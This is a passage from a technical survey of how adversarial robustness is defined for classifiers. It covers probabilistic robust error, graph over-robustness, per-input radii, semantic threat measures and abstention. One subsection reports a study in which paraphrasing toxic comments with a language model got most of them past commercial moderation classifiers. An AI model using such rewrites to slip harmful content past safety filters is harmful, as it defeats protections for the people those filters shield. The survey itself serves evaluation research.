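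Using this definition and assumptions about continuity and distance, Wang and colleagues prove that a classifier is not strong-robust if it uses even one feature the oracle doesn't need, however accurate it is. An attacker can change the unnecessary feature a great deal without affecting the oracle's judgment. A classifier that misses features the oracle needs can be strong-robust, but it can't be accurate. The proofs rely on knowing the oracle's features, which nobody can write down for human vision.

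### Matching the true probabilities

So far, we have assumed that each input has one true label. When labels are uncertain, the natural standard for judging a prediction is the true probability of each label. The usual way of training for robustness conflicts with this standard.

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, write the adversarial training objective of Mądry and colleagues in terms of probabilities. Let p(·|x) be the true label probabilities at x, and q(·|x) those that the network reports. The usual robust error is

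$$R_{\text{usual}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x')\big)\Big],$$

where x′ ranges over the neighbourhood of x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows without limit as q approaches 0 for a label that is certain under p.

A network that outputs the true probabilities everywhere often doesn't minimize this error, although it should. In the running example, such a network assigns label 1 probability 0 for inputs below 0.5 and probability 1 for inputs at or above 0.5. For the input 0.45, the objective compares label 0, which is certain at that input, with the network's output at 0.55, which assigns label 0 probability 0. The mismatch is infinite, so the average error is too.

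A different network could assign 50% to each label between 0.4 and 0.6 and predict the true label elsewhere. An attacker can force a mismatch of log 2, or 0.69, for inputs from 0.3 to 0.7, and none for the rest, so the average is 0.4 × 0.69 ≈ 0.28. The usual error is therefore lower for this network, which outputs 50% on a fifth of the interval, than for one that is correct everywhere.

Pang and colleagues replace p(·|x) with p(·|x′), and call the result the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE:

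$$R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x')\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x')\big)\Big].$$

This applies the exact-in-the-ball idea to probabilities. The true probabilities now have an error of zero, while the hedging network still has an error of 0.28. An attacker can still look for the point where the network's probabilities are furthest from the true ones, but a network is not penalized for following a real change in the probabilities.

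#### The bounds

To minimise SCORE directly, one would have to know how the true probabilities change as the input changes. For photographs nobody does, and Pang and colleagues found their estimates too noisy to use. They instead relate SCORE to the usual error. Replace KL with a true distance D, one that is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. Their Theorem 1 then states that

$$|R_{\text{usual}} - C| \;\le\; R_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R_{\text{usual}} + C, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'} D\big(p(\cdot \mid x),\, p(\cdot \mid x')\big)\Big].$$

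The constant C measures how much the true probabilities change within a neighbourhood, and it doesn't depend on the network. The upper bound follows from the triangle inequality. The distance from the network's output at x′ to the true probabilities at x′ is at most the distance from that same output to the true probabilities at x, plus the distance between the true probabilities at x and x′.

The lower bound implies that a SCORE of zero is possible only if the usual error equals C, so pushing the usual error below C moves the network away from the truth.

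A usual error equal to C doesn't guarantee a low SCORE, though. In the running example, let D be the absolute difference in the probability of label 1. Then C is 0.2, because the true probability changes from 0 to 1 within the neighbourhoods of a fifth of the inputs. Predicting the true probabilities gives a usual error of 0.2 and a SCORE of 0. The hedging network is off by 0.5 for inputs from 0.3 to 0.7, so its usual error and its SCORE are both 0.2. Both results are consistent with the bounds, which only place SCORE between 0 and 0.4. The upper bound is never smaller than C, so it can't show that a network is close to the true probabilities where they change a lot.

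#### The experiments

Pang and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task with one numerical input, two labels and known probabilities. They drew 60,000 examples, allowed perturbations of up to 1 and trained a small network. The network converged almost exactly to the true probabilities when trained with SCORE, but to an overly smooth curve when trained with the usual error.

Another run minimised the usual error with an ordinary Euclidean distance, for which C was about 0.12. SCORE fell along with the usual error for roughly the first 100 training steps. Once the usual error reached about 0.12, SCORE began to rise while the usual error kept falling, as the lower bound predicts.

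They suggest that this may explain robust overfitting, but do not claim that this is conclusive. The run resembles robust overfitting only loosely, because robust overfitting lowers robust accuracy on test images, whereas here the usual error kept falling and only the distance from the truth grew.

For photographs, their method amounts to ordinary adversarial training with a different loss. True distances worked poorly in practice, so they used the squared difference between the probabilities, still measured against the label of the original image. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised a small network's accuracy from 82.46% to 82.80% on unaltered images and from 48.39% to 49.63% under AutoAttack. For a much larger network trained with a million generated images, accuracy rose from 86.94% to 88.57% on unaltered images and from 63.58% to 63.74% under AutoAttack. These results ranked near the top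 of RobustBench in 2022, and the best networks have since passed 73% under AutoAttack. In the larger experiment they also lowered the weight on robustness, so the new loss may not account for all of the improvement.

More importantly, these figures don't test SCORE. When Pang and colleagues turn from probabilities to labels, they assume that the most probable label is constant in each neighbourhood. Under that assumption, their criterion and the usual one agree for every network, so they evaluate with standard robust accuracy. The assumption may be reasonable for most photographs at 8/255, but it excludes the cases where judging by the label of the perturbed input would change the result.

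### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Networks trained for robustness usually make more errors on unaltered images, and researchers disagree about whether this is inevitable, partly because of how robustness is defined. With a budget of 0.3 in the running example, the true rule has 100% accuracy and 40% robust accuracy, while a constant classifier has 50% for both. Optimising robust accuracy therefore means accepting lower accuracy, and more data won't help. The conflict disappears if robustness is measured by exact-in-the-ball error, because the true rule is then the best classifier for both accuracy and robustness.

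The usual definition also creates no conflict between accuracy and robustness if the true label is constant in every neighbourhood, since the true rule then makes no errors with or without an attack. With unlimited data, a learner that can represent the true rule could find it. Limited data can still cause a trade-off. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) presents a learning problem in which the best classifier does well on both measures, but adversarial training on a small sample still lowers ordinary accuracy. Pang and colleagues likewise expect an empirical trade-off to remain under SCORE when training data are scarce.

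A better definition can therefore remove only the part of the trade-off that comes from real changes in the label. On CIFAR-10 that part appears small. Most of the images the best network fails on still show their original class after the attack, so they would count as errors under any of the definitions.

### Graphs, where the right answer is computable

Measuring how much a definition matters requires data for which the true label of a perturbed input is known. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) generated such data in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*. They studied graph neural networks, which classify each node of a graph using its features and its links to other nodes. In a citation graph, for example, the nodes are papers and the task is to predict each paper's subject. An attacker adds or removes a few links. Nobody can determine the true labels in a large altered graph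 by looking at it, as people can with an altered picture.

Each artificial graph has 1,000 nodes. Each node has a class, chosen from two by a coin flip, and 21 features, drawn from a normal distribution centred on the average for that class. Two nodes are linked with probability 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't. A typical node therefore has about three links within its class and one outside it, which matches the citation dataset Cora. The parameter K sets how far apart the class averages are. At K = 0.1, the best possible accuracy is 50.8% using the features alone and 89.7% using the links as well. At K = 5, it is 99.3% using the features alone.

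The known probabilities determine the Bayes-optimal classifier, whose prediction serves as the true label before and after an attack. When the features carry little information, this classifier mostly counts links. Each link to a node of a given class multiplies the odds of that class by 0.63/0.15 = 4.2. If a node has three links to one class and one to the other, its most probable class changes once an attacker adds three links to the other class.

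Researchers often allow an attacker to make as many changes as the node has links, or two more. The table shows the percentage of new nodes whose most probable class changed when Gosch and colleagues used every allowed change on links to the wrong class.

| Link changes allowed | K = 0.1 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 35.9 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
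| 3 | 58.5 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 76.5 | 66.6 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| The node's number of links | 75.7 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| The node's number of links, plus 2 | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

At K = 1 and the largest budget, a classifier that withstood every attack would misclassify almost every attacked node. The same budgets are much less harmful when the features nearly determine the class. Gosch and colleagues describe the percentages as lower bounds.

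#### Measuring excess robustness

They call a classifier over-robust at a node if it is right before the attack and keeps its answer after the true class has changed, which is the graph version of an invariance-based adversarial example. To measure this, they count how many link changes a classifier withstands at each node, divide by the node's number of links and average over the nodes. R(f) is this average for a classifier f without regard to the true class. R(f, g) counts only the changes that leave the answer of the Bayes-optimal classifier g alone. The over-robust share is

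$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{R(f, g)}{R(f)}.$$

Suppose a node has four links, its true class changes when the third new link is added, and the classifier's prediction stays the same through all four additions. The classifier's ordinary robustness on this node is 4/4 = 1. Only the first two additions preserve the true class, so R(f, g) is 0.5 and half of the measured robustness is excess.

Gosch and colleagues tested six graph architectures, and all had a substantial over-robust share when the links mattered. They used a deliberately weak attack that adds links to nodes of the other class with the most similar features, and set the budget to the node's number of links. These are some of the results:

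| Classifier | Attack | K | Over-robust share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network (GCN) | Weak | 0.5 | 30.3% |
| GCN with label propagation | Weak | 0.5 | 20.9% |
| Network that ignores links | Weak | 0.1 | 43% |
| GCN | Nettack | 0.5 | 11.4% |
| Network that ignores links | Nettack | 2 | 19.2% |

A network that ignores links can't change its answer when links change, so it shows the most over-robustness that the weak attack can reveal. The graph networks came close to this maximum. Label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the links, had the lowest share of over-robustness when used alone. Adding it to a graph network reduced over-robustness without lowering accuracy, and often improved resistance to ordinary adversarial examples. This makes sense because the graph networks receive their neighbours' features but not their known labels. If a new neighbour has familiar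 features, the network has little evidence that the neighbour belongs to the other class.

The over-robust shares depend heavily on the attack. Nettack, an established attack that picks its changes to fool the classifier, finds weaknesses sooner, so less robustness counts as excessive. A very fragile classifier would have an over-robust share near zero because its prediction would change long before the true class did, so the share means little without R(f, g). Gosch and colleagues found that ordinary robustness ranked the classifiers in the same order as the corrected measure under strong attacks, but that the rankings could change considerably under weak ones.

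They also prove that a classifier can be both robust and optimally accurate in this setting. If the set of available classifiers includes a Bayes-optimal one, then minimising the ordinary error plus any weighted sum of the adversarial and over-robust errors always gives a Bayes-optimal classifier. The sum has to include the ordinary error because low robustness errors alone don't ensure good predictions. As with SCORE, the theorem shows that such a classifier exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

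For real graphs, the Bayes-optimal classifier is unknown. On a version of the Cora citation graph, a GCN's predictions for most nodes stayed the same even after more link changes than the nodes had links. For nodes with a single link, the median number of changes withstood was more than ten. On the artificial graphs, this many changes would usually alter the true class. Gosch and colleagues therefore suspect over-robustness, but a real paper's features may identify its subject well enough to justify ignoring ten unusual links.

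### The missing labels

All of these corrections require the true label of an input that nobody has collected. Gourdeau and colleagues name this as the obvious disadvantage of the exact-in-the-ball error. The constant-in-the-ball error needs only the labels already in the dataset, whereas the exact-in-the-ball error requires someone to label every suspicious point in the neighbourhood. An attack also has to find the points where the classifier and the true label disagree. Ordinary attacks follow the gradient of the network's loss, but a program has no such gradient to follow for people's judgements.

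True labels are easier to obtain for some tasks than for photographs. Wang and colleagues describe attacks that alter a malicious PDF file until a classifier accepts it as harmless. A tester can find the true label of the altered file by opening it in a virtual machine and watching what it does. This is too slow to do for every file that arrives, which is the only reason the classifier is needed, but a tester can do it for each successful attack.

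*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) considers a learner that can request the true label of any point close to a training example, and proves a lower bound on the number of requests needed. It then considers a more powerful helper, which returns a point close to a training example that the classifier gets wrong, if one exists. This help makes robust learning possible without assumptions about the distribution, and the paper gives algorithms and bounds on the number of requests for attackers of bounded precision. For photographs, the helper would have to be a person who could search all the images close to a training example for mistakes.

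Diochnos and colleagues distinguish the exact-in-the-ball error, which is what a tester wants to know, from the other two errors, which are ways to estimate it when the labels are missing. This seems to me the right response. Falling back on the original label is then acceptable where few inputs lie near a true boundary. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) uses the exact error because its problems have considerable probability near the boundary.

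It is hard to tell which case applies, and the distances between collected images are not enough to decide. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* suggests that the classes in CIFAR-10, such as boats and dogs, are well separated, while a few strokes can turn a handwritten 3 in MNIST into an 8. But measured by the ℓ∞ distances between collected images, the classes in MNIST are better separated than those in CIFAR-10.

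The fallback's error is at most the share of inputs with more than one true label nearby. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this share is about 3% or more, based on the deceptive images that Bartoldson and colleagues found.

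## Neighbourhoods fitted to the input and to its meaning

Judging a prediction by the perturbed input's own label requires labels that nobody has collected. Another approach uses the original input's label, but requires the classifier to predict it only where it is still correct. The neighbourhood then shrinks near a true class boundary, or changes shape to exclude perturbations that alter the class.

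### A radius for each input

In the running example, let the radius at x be

$$r(x) = \min(0.1,\; |x - 0.5|),$$

and require a constant label under every change strictly smaller than r(x). At 0.2 the radius is still 0.1. At 0.45 it is 0.05, so the neighbourhood runs from 0.4 up to, but not including, 0.5, and the true rule returns 0 throughout. At 0.5 the radius is zero and the criterion requires nothing of the neighbouring inputs. The true rule therefore makes no errors. The words "strictly smaller" matter here. If changes of exactly r(x) counted, every input from 0.4 to 0.5 could reach 0.5, where the label is 1, and the true rule would fail on 10% of inputs.

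A fixed radius can also be too small. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, place four points in a plane. Two on the left have different labels and heights of 0.9 and 1.1, so no radius above 0.1 works for both. Two on the right have different labels and heights of 0.9 and 2. A horizontal boundary at height 1 is optimal for a radius of 0.1, but it passes very close to the lower point on the right, which could have had a much larger margin. They also prove that, for some distributions, a radius slightly above the safe value makes the classifier with the best robust accuracy disagree with the Bayes-optimal one on half of all inputs.

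Their remedy, which they also defend in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022), takes the radius from the Bayes-optimal classifier F\*. Let B<sub>F</sub>(x) be the largest ball around x in which F gives a single label. The classifier F makes an error on an input x with label y if

$$F(x) \ne y \quad \text{or} \quad B_{F^*}(x) \not\subseteq B_F(x).$$

F must be constant wherever F\* is constant around x. Because F\* is arbitrary on inputs that never occur, the definition gives each such input the label of the nearer class.

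Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, extend the Bayes-optimal classifier in the same way, and call the result the neighbourhood preserving Bayes optimal classifier. But they require a constant label over a region that is not a ball. Let A<sub>x</sub> be the set of inputs whose most probable label differs from that of x, together with any exact ties. The region is

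$$V_x = \{x' : d(x, x') < d(x', A_x)\},$$

the points closer to x than to any member of A<sub>x</sub>. For the input 0.7 in the running example, this region is everything above 0.6, whereas the largest ball runs from 0.5 to 0.9.

The true rule has no errors under any of these criteria, but the criteria give very different results for imperfect classifiers. The table gives the share of inputs with an error under each criterion.

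| Classifier | Capped radius r(x) | Largest ball | Region V<sub>x</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rule (switches at 0.5) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Switches at 0.501 | 10.1% | 50% | 0.2% |
| Switches at 0.55 | 15% | 50% | 10% |
| Always answers 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The largest ball around any input above 0.5 extends down to 0.5. A classifier that switches at 0.501 therefore fails at every input above 0.5, even at 0.9, and scores no better than one that always answers 1. The cap of 0.1 limits this effect to inputs near the boundary. The region V<sub>x</sub> stops halfway between x and the boundary, so a small mistake affects only the inputs closest to the boundary.

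Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that their classifier is as accurate over these regions as the Bayes-optimal classifier is on unperturbed inputs. Another classifier with that accuracy may be robust over a larger region at some inputs and a smaller one at others, but it cannot be robust over a strictly larger region at every input.

They also prove that simple methods can learn to meet the criterion. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels an input by a vote among the k closest training examples. For ordinary accuracy to approach the optimum, k has to grow with the number of examples n, but more slowly than n. For accuracy over the regions V<sub>x</sub>, shrunk by any fixed factor, k also has to grow faster than log n. If k grows only in proportion to log n, the method fails even when inputs are spread evenly over [0,1] and the probability of label 1 equals x. The vote has to be right at every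 point of the region, so one cluster of unrepresentative training labels is enough to cause an error.

### Radii estimated from data

Both definitions depend on the true label probabilities. Chowdhury and Urner propose a substitute that needs only a labelled dataset. The radius of each example's neighbourhood is the distance to the nearest example with a different label, multiplied by a constant c. If c is at most ½, the neighbourhoods of examples with different labels never overlap.

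A neighbourhood can still cross the true boundary. Take the earlier dataset with inputs 0.2 and 0.42, labelled 0, and 0.7 and 0.8, labelled 1. The nearest differently labelled example to 0.42 is 0.28 away, so with c = ½ its neighbourhood has radius 0.14 and extends to 0.56. The true label changes at 0.5, so the true rule fails the criterion at 0.42, and a classifier trained on points from this neighbourhood would learn the label 0 for inputs between 0.5 and 0.56.

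More data reduce this problem, because the closest examples on either side approach 0.5. Chowdhury and Urner prove that copying the label of the nearest training point still approaches perfect accuracy when the classifier is trained on points drawn from these neighbourhoods. The number of examples in their bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the theorem is of little use for images. The theorem also assumes that labels are certain. A single example at 0.23 with the wrong label 1 would cut the radius at 0.2 to 0.015, and would get its own neighbourhood, where the classifier should return 1.

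### Choosing radii during training

In high dimensions, researchers have instead used the network itself to set the radii. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, start from a picture of a bird whose neighbourhood at 8/255 contains pictures of a deer. Their method keeps a separate budget for each training image and updates it as follows:

1. For the first few passes through the data (usually ten on CIFAR-10), train with one fixed budget for all images.
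2. After that, attack each image with a budget slightly larger than its current one. If the network still gives the recorded label, adopt the larger budget.
3. If the attack succeeds, try again with the current budget, and keep it if the network withstands this attack.
4. If that attack succeeds too, reduce the budget by one small step.
5. Average the result with the image's previous budget, attack the image within the new one, and train on the attacked image. If the network misclassifies the unaltered image, train on that image instead.

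The table compares this method with training at a fixed budget. "Attacked" means accuracy under projected gradient descent with 1,000 steps.

| Data and network | Test budget | Unaltered, fixed | Unaltered, adaptive | Attacked, fixed | Attacked, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 83.20% | 87.26% | 42.36% | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 8/255 | 86.85% | 91.34% | 44.84% | 46.54% |
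| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 55.11% | 63.90% | 19.91% | 17.11% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 50.99% | 62.71% | 50.89% | 61.52% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 16/255 | 50.99% | 62.71% | 35.82% | 22.72% |

Accuracy on unaltered images rose by 4 to 12 percentage points. Robust accuracy usually changed little on the CIFAR datasets at a test budget of 8/255, but on ImageNet it rose by about 11 points at 4/255 and fell by 13 at 16/255. The ImageNet attacks had to produce one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than producing any wrong class. These figures are now mainly of historical interest.

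Balaji and colleagues found that many images with small budgets looked ambiguous and that perturbations of 16/255 made them look like another class, while images with large budgets kept a clear class. They describe parallel work by Ding and colleagues (2018), which also adapts the margin to each image but aims mainly to improve robustness.

#### When the model sets its own test

The method reduces an image's budget when an attack fools the network, but it never checks whether the attack has changed the image's true class. So a small budget may mean either that the image is close to a true class boundary or that the network's boundary is in the wrong place.

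Suppose the prediction of a network in the running example changes at 0.55, and the nearest training example above that point is at 0.6. The true label stays the same within 0.1 of this example, but the network's prediction changes after 0.05, so the budget settles near 0.05. Training then uses only perturbations that the network already classifies correctly, and the error between 0.5 and 0.55 remains. A fixed budget of 0.1 would have produced attacks in that interval with the correct label 1.

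The method's first step is meant to prevent this problem. Balaji and colleagues explain that without it, the budgets would shrink rapidly because a network's predictions start out random. When they left the step out on CIFAR-10, the smaller network's accuracy under attack fell from 41.16% to 38.08%. Their published scores avoid the circularity because they tested every image at the same budget. A score that used the network's own radii at test time would not penalise its mistakes.

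Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, propose a score that comes close to this. They divide each test input's radius by a function of the network's loss, so that a small radius costs less on an input the network finds difficult:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{r(x_i)}{g(\ell_i)}, \qquad g(\ell) = -\log(e^{\ell} - 1).$$

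Here r(x<sub>i</sub>) is the distance to the classifier's own boundary, or zero for a misclassified input, and ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the loss. R is meant not to depend on whether the test set happens to contain easy or hard inputs. This holds for two-class logistic regression, where the difference between the class scores is linear in the input. Every correctly classified input then contributes the same amount, and R equals the accuracy divided by the steepness of that difference.

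But moving the boundary from 0.5 to 0.55 without changing the steepness lowers R by only 5%, all of it from the loss of accuracy. An input at 0.56 now has a radius of 0.01 instead of 0.06, but R does not penalise this because the network's confidence is low there. Like the score-based definition of global robustness, R depends on the scale of the scores.

*Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RobustLT, a training method that varies the perturbation budget by class and by training step. It gives rare classes larger perturbations because networks trained on uneven data tend to favour the common ones. This corrects an imbalance in the data, but isn't designed to find where a particular image's true label changes.

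### Directions that change the class

Even the best radius treats all directions alike, so it doesn't distinguish adding harmless noise to the goldfinch photograph from replacing the bird with a pineapple. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures a perturbation by how far it moves towards another class.

They call a perturbation δ adversarial for a classifier F at x if x + δ is a valid input with the same true label as x and F misclassifies it. This matches the earlier definition of an ordinary adversarial example, except that F may already misclassify x, in which case the zero perturbation counts as adversarial. The definition still excludes invariance-based examples.

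Their threat measure, projected displacement, uses the unsafe directions at x, which are the directions in which the true label eventually changes. Each direction u has length 1, and g(x, u) is the distance one can travel along it before leaving the class of x. The threat is

$$d(x, \delta) = \sup_{u} \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u\rangle,\, 0)}{g(x, u)},$$

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ moves along u. At 0.45 in the running example, the only unsafe direction is upward, with g = 0.05. Adding 0.03 has a threat of 0.6, adding 0.1 has a threat of 2, and subtracting 0.3 has a threat of 0. The true rule is robust to every perturbation with a threat of at most 1, apart from those that land exactly on the boundary, which the paper's assumptions exclude.

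For photographs, nobody knows where the true label changes, so Muthukumar and colleagues estimate the threat from labelled images:

1. Choose 50 representative training images from each class.
2. For a given image x, treat the direction from x to each representative of another class as unsafe. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, this gives almost 50,000 directions.
3. Set g to half the distance between x and the representative.
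4. Compute how far the perturbation moves along each direction, divide by g, and take the largest result.

The factor of one half is a guess. Without it, a perturbation could move an input almost all the way to a picture of another class and still have a threat below 1. On the four-input dataset, the estimate is wrong in the same way as the estimated radius. Moving 0.42 to 0.55 changes the true label, but the threat is 0.13/0.14, or about 0.93.

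#### The ImageNet experiments

To test the measure, Muthukumar and colleagues applied 150 common corruptions to 5,000 images and treated these changes as safe. The corruptions were 30 kinds of noise, blur, compression, weather and similar effects, each at five strengths. The unsafe perturbations turned one photograph into another of a different class.

The ℓ∞ distance couldn't separate harmless corruptions from replacements of the whole picture, because many corruptions change at least one pixel as much as a replacement does. Projected displacement assigned most corruptions a threat below 1 and the replacements a higher threat. DreamSim separated them about as well, but it is a neural network that must be trained on people's judgements of similarity, and attackers can fool such networks too.

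This test is fairly easy because replacing a whole photograph obviously changes the class, and the measure uses directions towards other whole photographs. A small edit that draws a different object may not point towards any of the chosen images, so it could change the class while having a low threat value. The experiment doesn't include such edits or human labels for the corrupted pictures. The paper acknowledges that the strongest weather effects remove most of what makes a picture recognisable.

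The measure can also use the object's location. With a mask that excludes the background, the threat of one background-only corruption fell from 1.4 to 0, while the threat of a corruption to the object rose from 0.68 to 1.78. This suits a classifier that should ignore backgrounds, provided the mask covers the right object.

Muthukumar and colleagues also retested networks from RobustBench. They ran AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, then reduced each perturbation until its threat was within the limit. The best network's robust accuracy rose from 25% to 32%, and another's rose from 4% to 17%. As the paper defines the test, the limit on the threat was also 16/255, or about 0.06. This is far below the value of 1 at which the class should change, so the gains don't show that the original test penalised legitimate label changes. AutoAttack also wasn't designed for the new measure, and the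 paper notes that adapted attacks often lower the scores.

### Rewriting a text

Counting edits works even worse for text. Changing "the film was good" to "the film was not good" adds one word and reverses the sentiment. "I enjoyed it from start to finish" shares no words with the original sentence but keeps its label. A criterion based on the number of changed words would require the same label for the first two sentences but not for the first and third.

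Researchers therefore often test classifiers with paraphrases. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested four commercial classifiers that flag harmful text: OpenAI's Moderation API, Perspective API, and services from Google and Clarifai. They rewrote comments by back-translation, which means translating a sentence into German and back into English, and by asking the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo for a paraphrase.

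Back-translation left most predictions unchanged. Paraphrasing caused three of the four classifiers, all except Google's, to accept most of the comments they had previously flagged. On a set of Reddit comments, OpenAI's classifier still flagged only 35% after paraphrasing.

Some of these changes were correct. When Achara and Chhabra checked paraphrases of harmful comments by hand, 19 of 200 from one collection and 16 of 100 from the Reddit set had become harmless. A test that requires the label to stay the same would count a correct label on any of these paraphrases as an error.

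The legitimate changes are too few to explain the result. OpenAI's classifier changed its answer on 65% of the comments it had flagged. If the 16% also holds for those comments, legitimate changes account for at most 16 of the 65 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the hand check covered harmful comments rather than the comments the classifier had flagged.

Their summary measure of robustness is the absolute difference between the shares of comments flagged before and after rewriting, so it can miss changes in opposite directions. If ten comments change from harmful to safe and ten others change from safe to harmful, the measure is zero, even though the classifier has changed its answer on twenty comments. The separate rates for flagged and accepted comments avoid this problem.

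In a paraphrase test, people also have to check that each paraphrase keeps the original's label, or at least audit a sample. The program that writes the paraphrases can't be relied on for this, since GPT-3.5 Turbo was supposed to preserve the meaning and still made about one in eight harmful comments harmless. Checking for general similarity isn't enough either, because a rewrite can keep the topic and argument of an insulting comment while removing the insult. With a sample of 100, the 16% could easily be off by seven percentage points in either direction.

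### Certifying a change described in words

A different approach uses language to define the permitted change to a picture. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) applies it to CLIP, a type of model that converts pictures and texts into vectors of length 1 in the same space. CLIP classifies a picture by choosing the label whose text vector is closest to the picture's vector.

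To certify a picture of gyoza (Japanese dumplings) against a change of shape, the method takes the vectors of "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". These two vectors span a plane. The method splits the picture's vector into a part in that plane and a remainder, then rotates the first part towards the second text and keeps the remainder fixed. If φ is the angle of rotation, the difference between the scores of any two labels has the form

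$$m(\varphi) = A\cos\varphi + B\sin\varphi + C.$$

One can solve exactly for the angles at which this difference is zero. Sorting these angles for all pairs of labels divides the path into intervals on which the prediction provably stays the same. For the gyoza, the predicted label stays the same for the first 77% of the path and then changes to "samosa".

The proof covers a path through the space of vectors, which may not match how a real object changes. Yang and colleagues therefore compared it with paths fitted to sequences of real or generated pictures. For each path, they computed the share on which the label stays the same as at the start. On photographs of cars that differ in colour, the shares for the text-based and fitted paths differed by 11.3 percentage points on average, compared with 32.8 for an earlier method that follows a straight line between two pictures. On aircraft backgrounds,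 the text-based method did slightly worse than the earlier one, with an average difference of 14.9 points against 13.0.

These comparisons have weaknesses that the paper mostly acknowledges. A vision-language model ordered the real pictures, so the reference isn't independent of this kind of model. Several of the differences are exactly zero, which can happen because the label never changes on the reference path. The method can also allow for a mismatch between pictures and texts, but the user has to choose the size of the mismatch, since estimating it would require more human annotation.

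The certificate also doesn't show whether the classifier was right to change its answer. The prompt describes a triangular gyoza, which is still a gyoza, so the switch to "samosa" looks like an error. But the pictures in the dataset closest to the end of the path are samosas, and a person shown one of them would probably call it a samosa. The method produces only a vector, so there is no changed picture to look at to settle the question.

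## Exempting inputs near the boundary by abstention or low confidence

Every violation of strict global invariance involves two inputs with different predicted labels. A non-constant classifier can therefore meet a global requirement that exempts inputs close to the decision boundary. The classifier can mark these inputs itself by abstaining or reporting low confidence. Such criteria compare a classifier's outputs only with each other, so checking them doesn't require true labels for perturbed inputs.

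### A band without an answer

Leino and colleagues give the classifier an extra output, ⊥, which means that it abstains. Their version of global robustness allows two nearby inputs to differ only if at least one of them gets ⊥:

$$\|x_1 - x_2\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x_1) = F(x_2)\ \text{ or }\ F(x_1) = \bot\ \text{ or }\ F(x_2) = \bot \quad \text{for all } x_1, x_2.$$

A walk in small steps between inputs with different labels no longer produces a contradiction, because it can pass through inputs where the classifier abstains. Regions with different labels must be more than ε apart.

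An ordinary network can be made to satisfy this definition as follows:

1. For each label i, find an upper bound K<sub>i</sub> on the Lipschitz constant of the score f<sub>i</sub>.
2. For an input x with top label j, compute a score for abstaining at a chosen radius r:

$$f_\bot(x) = \max_{i \ne j}\big(f_i(x) + (K_i + K_j)\,r\big).$$

3. Abstain if this score is at least as high as the top label's score. Otherwise, return the top label.

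The abstention score adds to each rival's score the most that the rival could gain on the top label within distance r. Take the earlier example, with scores of 5 and 2 and both constants equal to 4. The network answers at a radius of 0.3, where the abstention score is 4.4, but abstains at a radius of 0.4, where the abstention score rises to 5.2 and exceeds the top label's score of 5.

Theorem 1 of Leino and colleagues states that whenever the new classifier does not abstain, it gives the original network's label, and the original network is locally robust at that input with radius r. Theorem 2 states that if r = ε/2, the new classifier is globally robust at ε. Half the radius is enough because, by the earlier midpoint argument, two inputs with different labels that are both locally robust at ε/2 must be more than ε apart.

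In the running example, the scores are again x for label 1 and 1 − x for label 0. Neither score changes by more than 1 per unit of input, and the classifier abstains exactly when the input is within r of 0.5. Global robustness at 0.1 needs r = 0.05, so the classifier abstains from 0.45 to 0.55, or on 10% of inputs. No classifier that uses both labels can abstain on fewer, because the gap between their regions must be at least 0.1 wide. Certifying every answer at a radius of 0.1 needs r = 0.1, which raises abstention to 20% of inputs.

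These figures assume the bounds K<sub>i</sub> are exact. If the best available bound were 2 instead of 1, the classifier would abstain on twice as many inputs for the same guarantee.

### Bounds for real networks

For a network with many layers, Leino and colleagues bound how much each layer can magnify the difference between two inputs, and multiply these bounds together. For a CIFAR-10 network trained in the ordinary way, the product was about 12 million, which is too large to be useful. They therefore train the network with an extra label for abstention, ⊥, which is never correct. Training penalises the network whenever it abstains, so it learns to score the top class well above the others and to change its scores slowly as the input changes. This reduced the bound to about 16.

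The table gives their main results from 2021, with distances measured in ℓ2. "Certified" is the share of test images on which the network was correct and did not abstain. The last column shows the best earlier result with a deterministic proof.

| Data | Radius | Accuracy, ignoring ⊥ | Accuracy under PGD | Certified | Earlier best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.0% | 97.8% | 95.7% | 94.0% |
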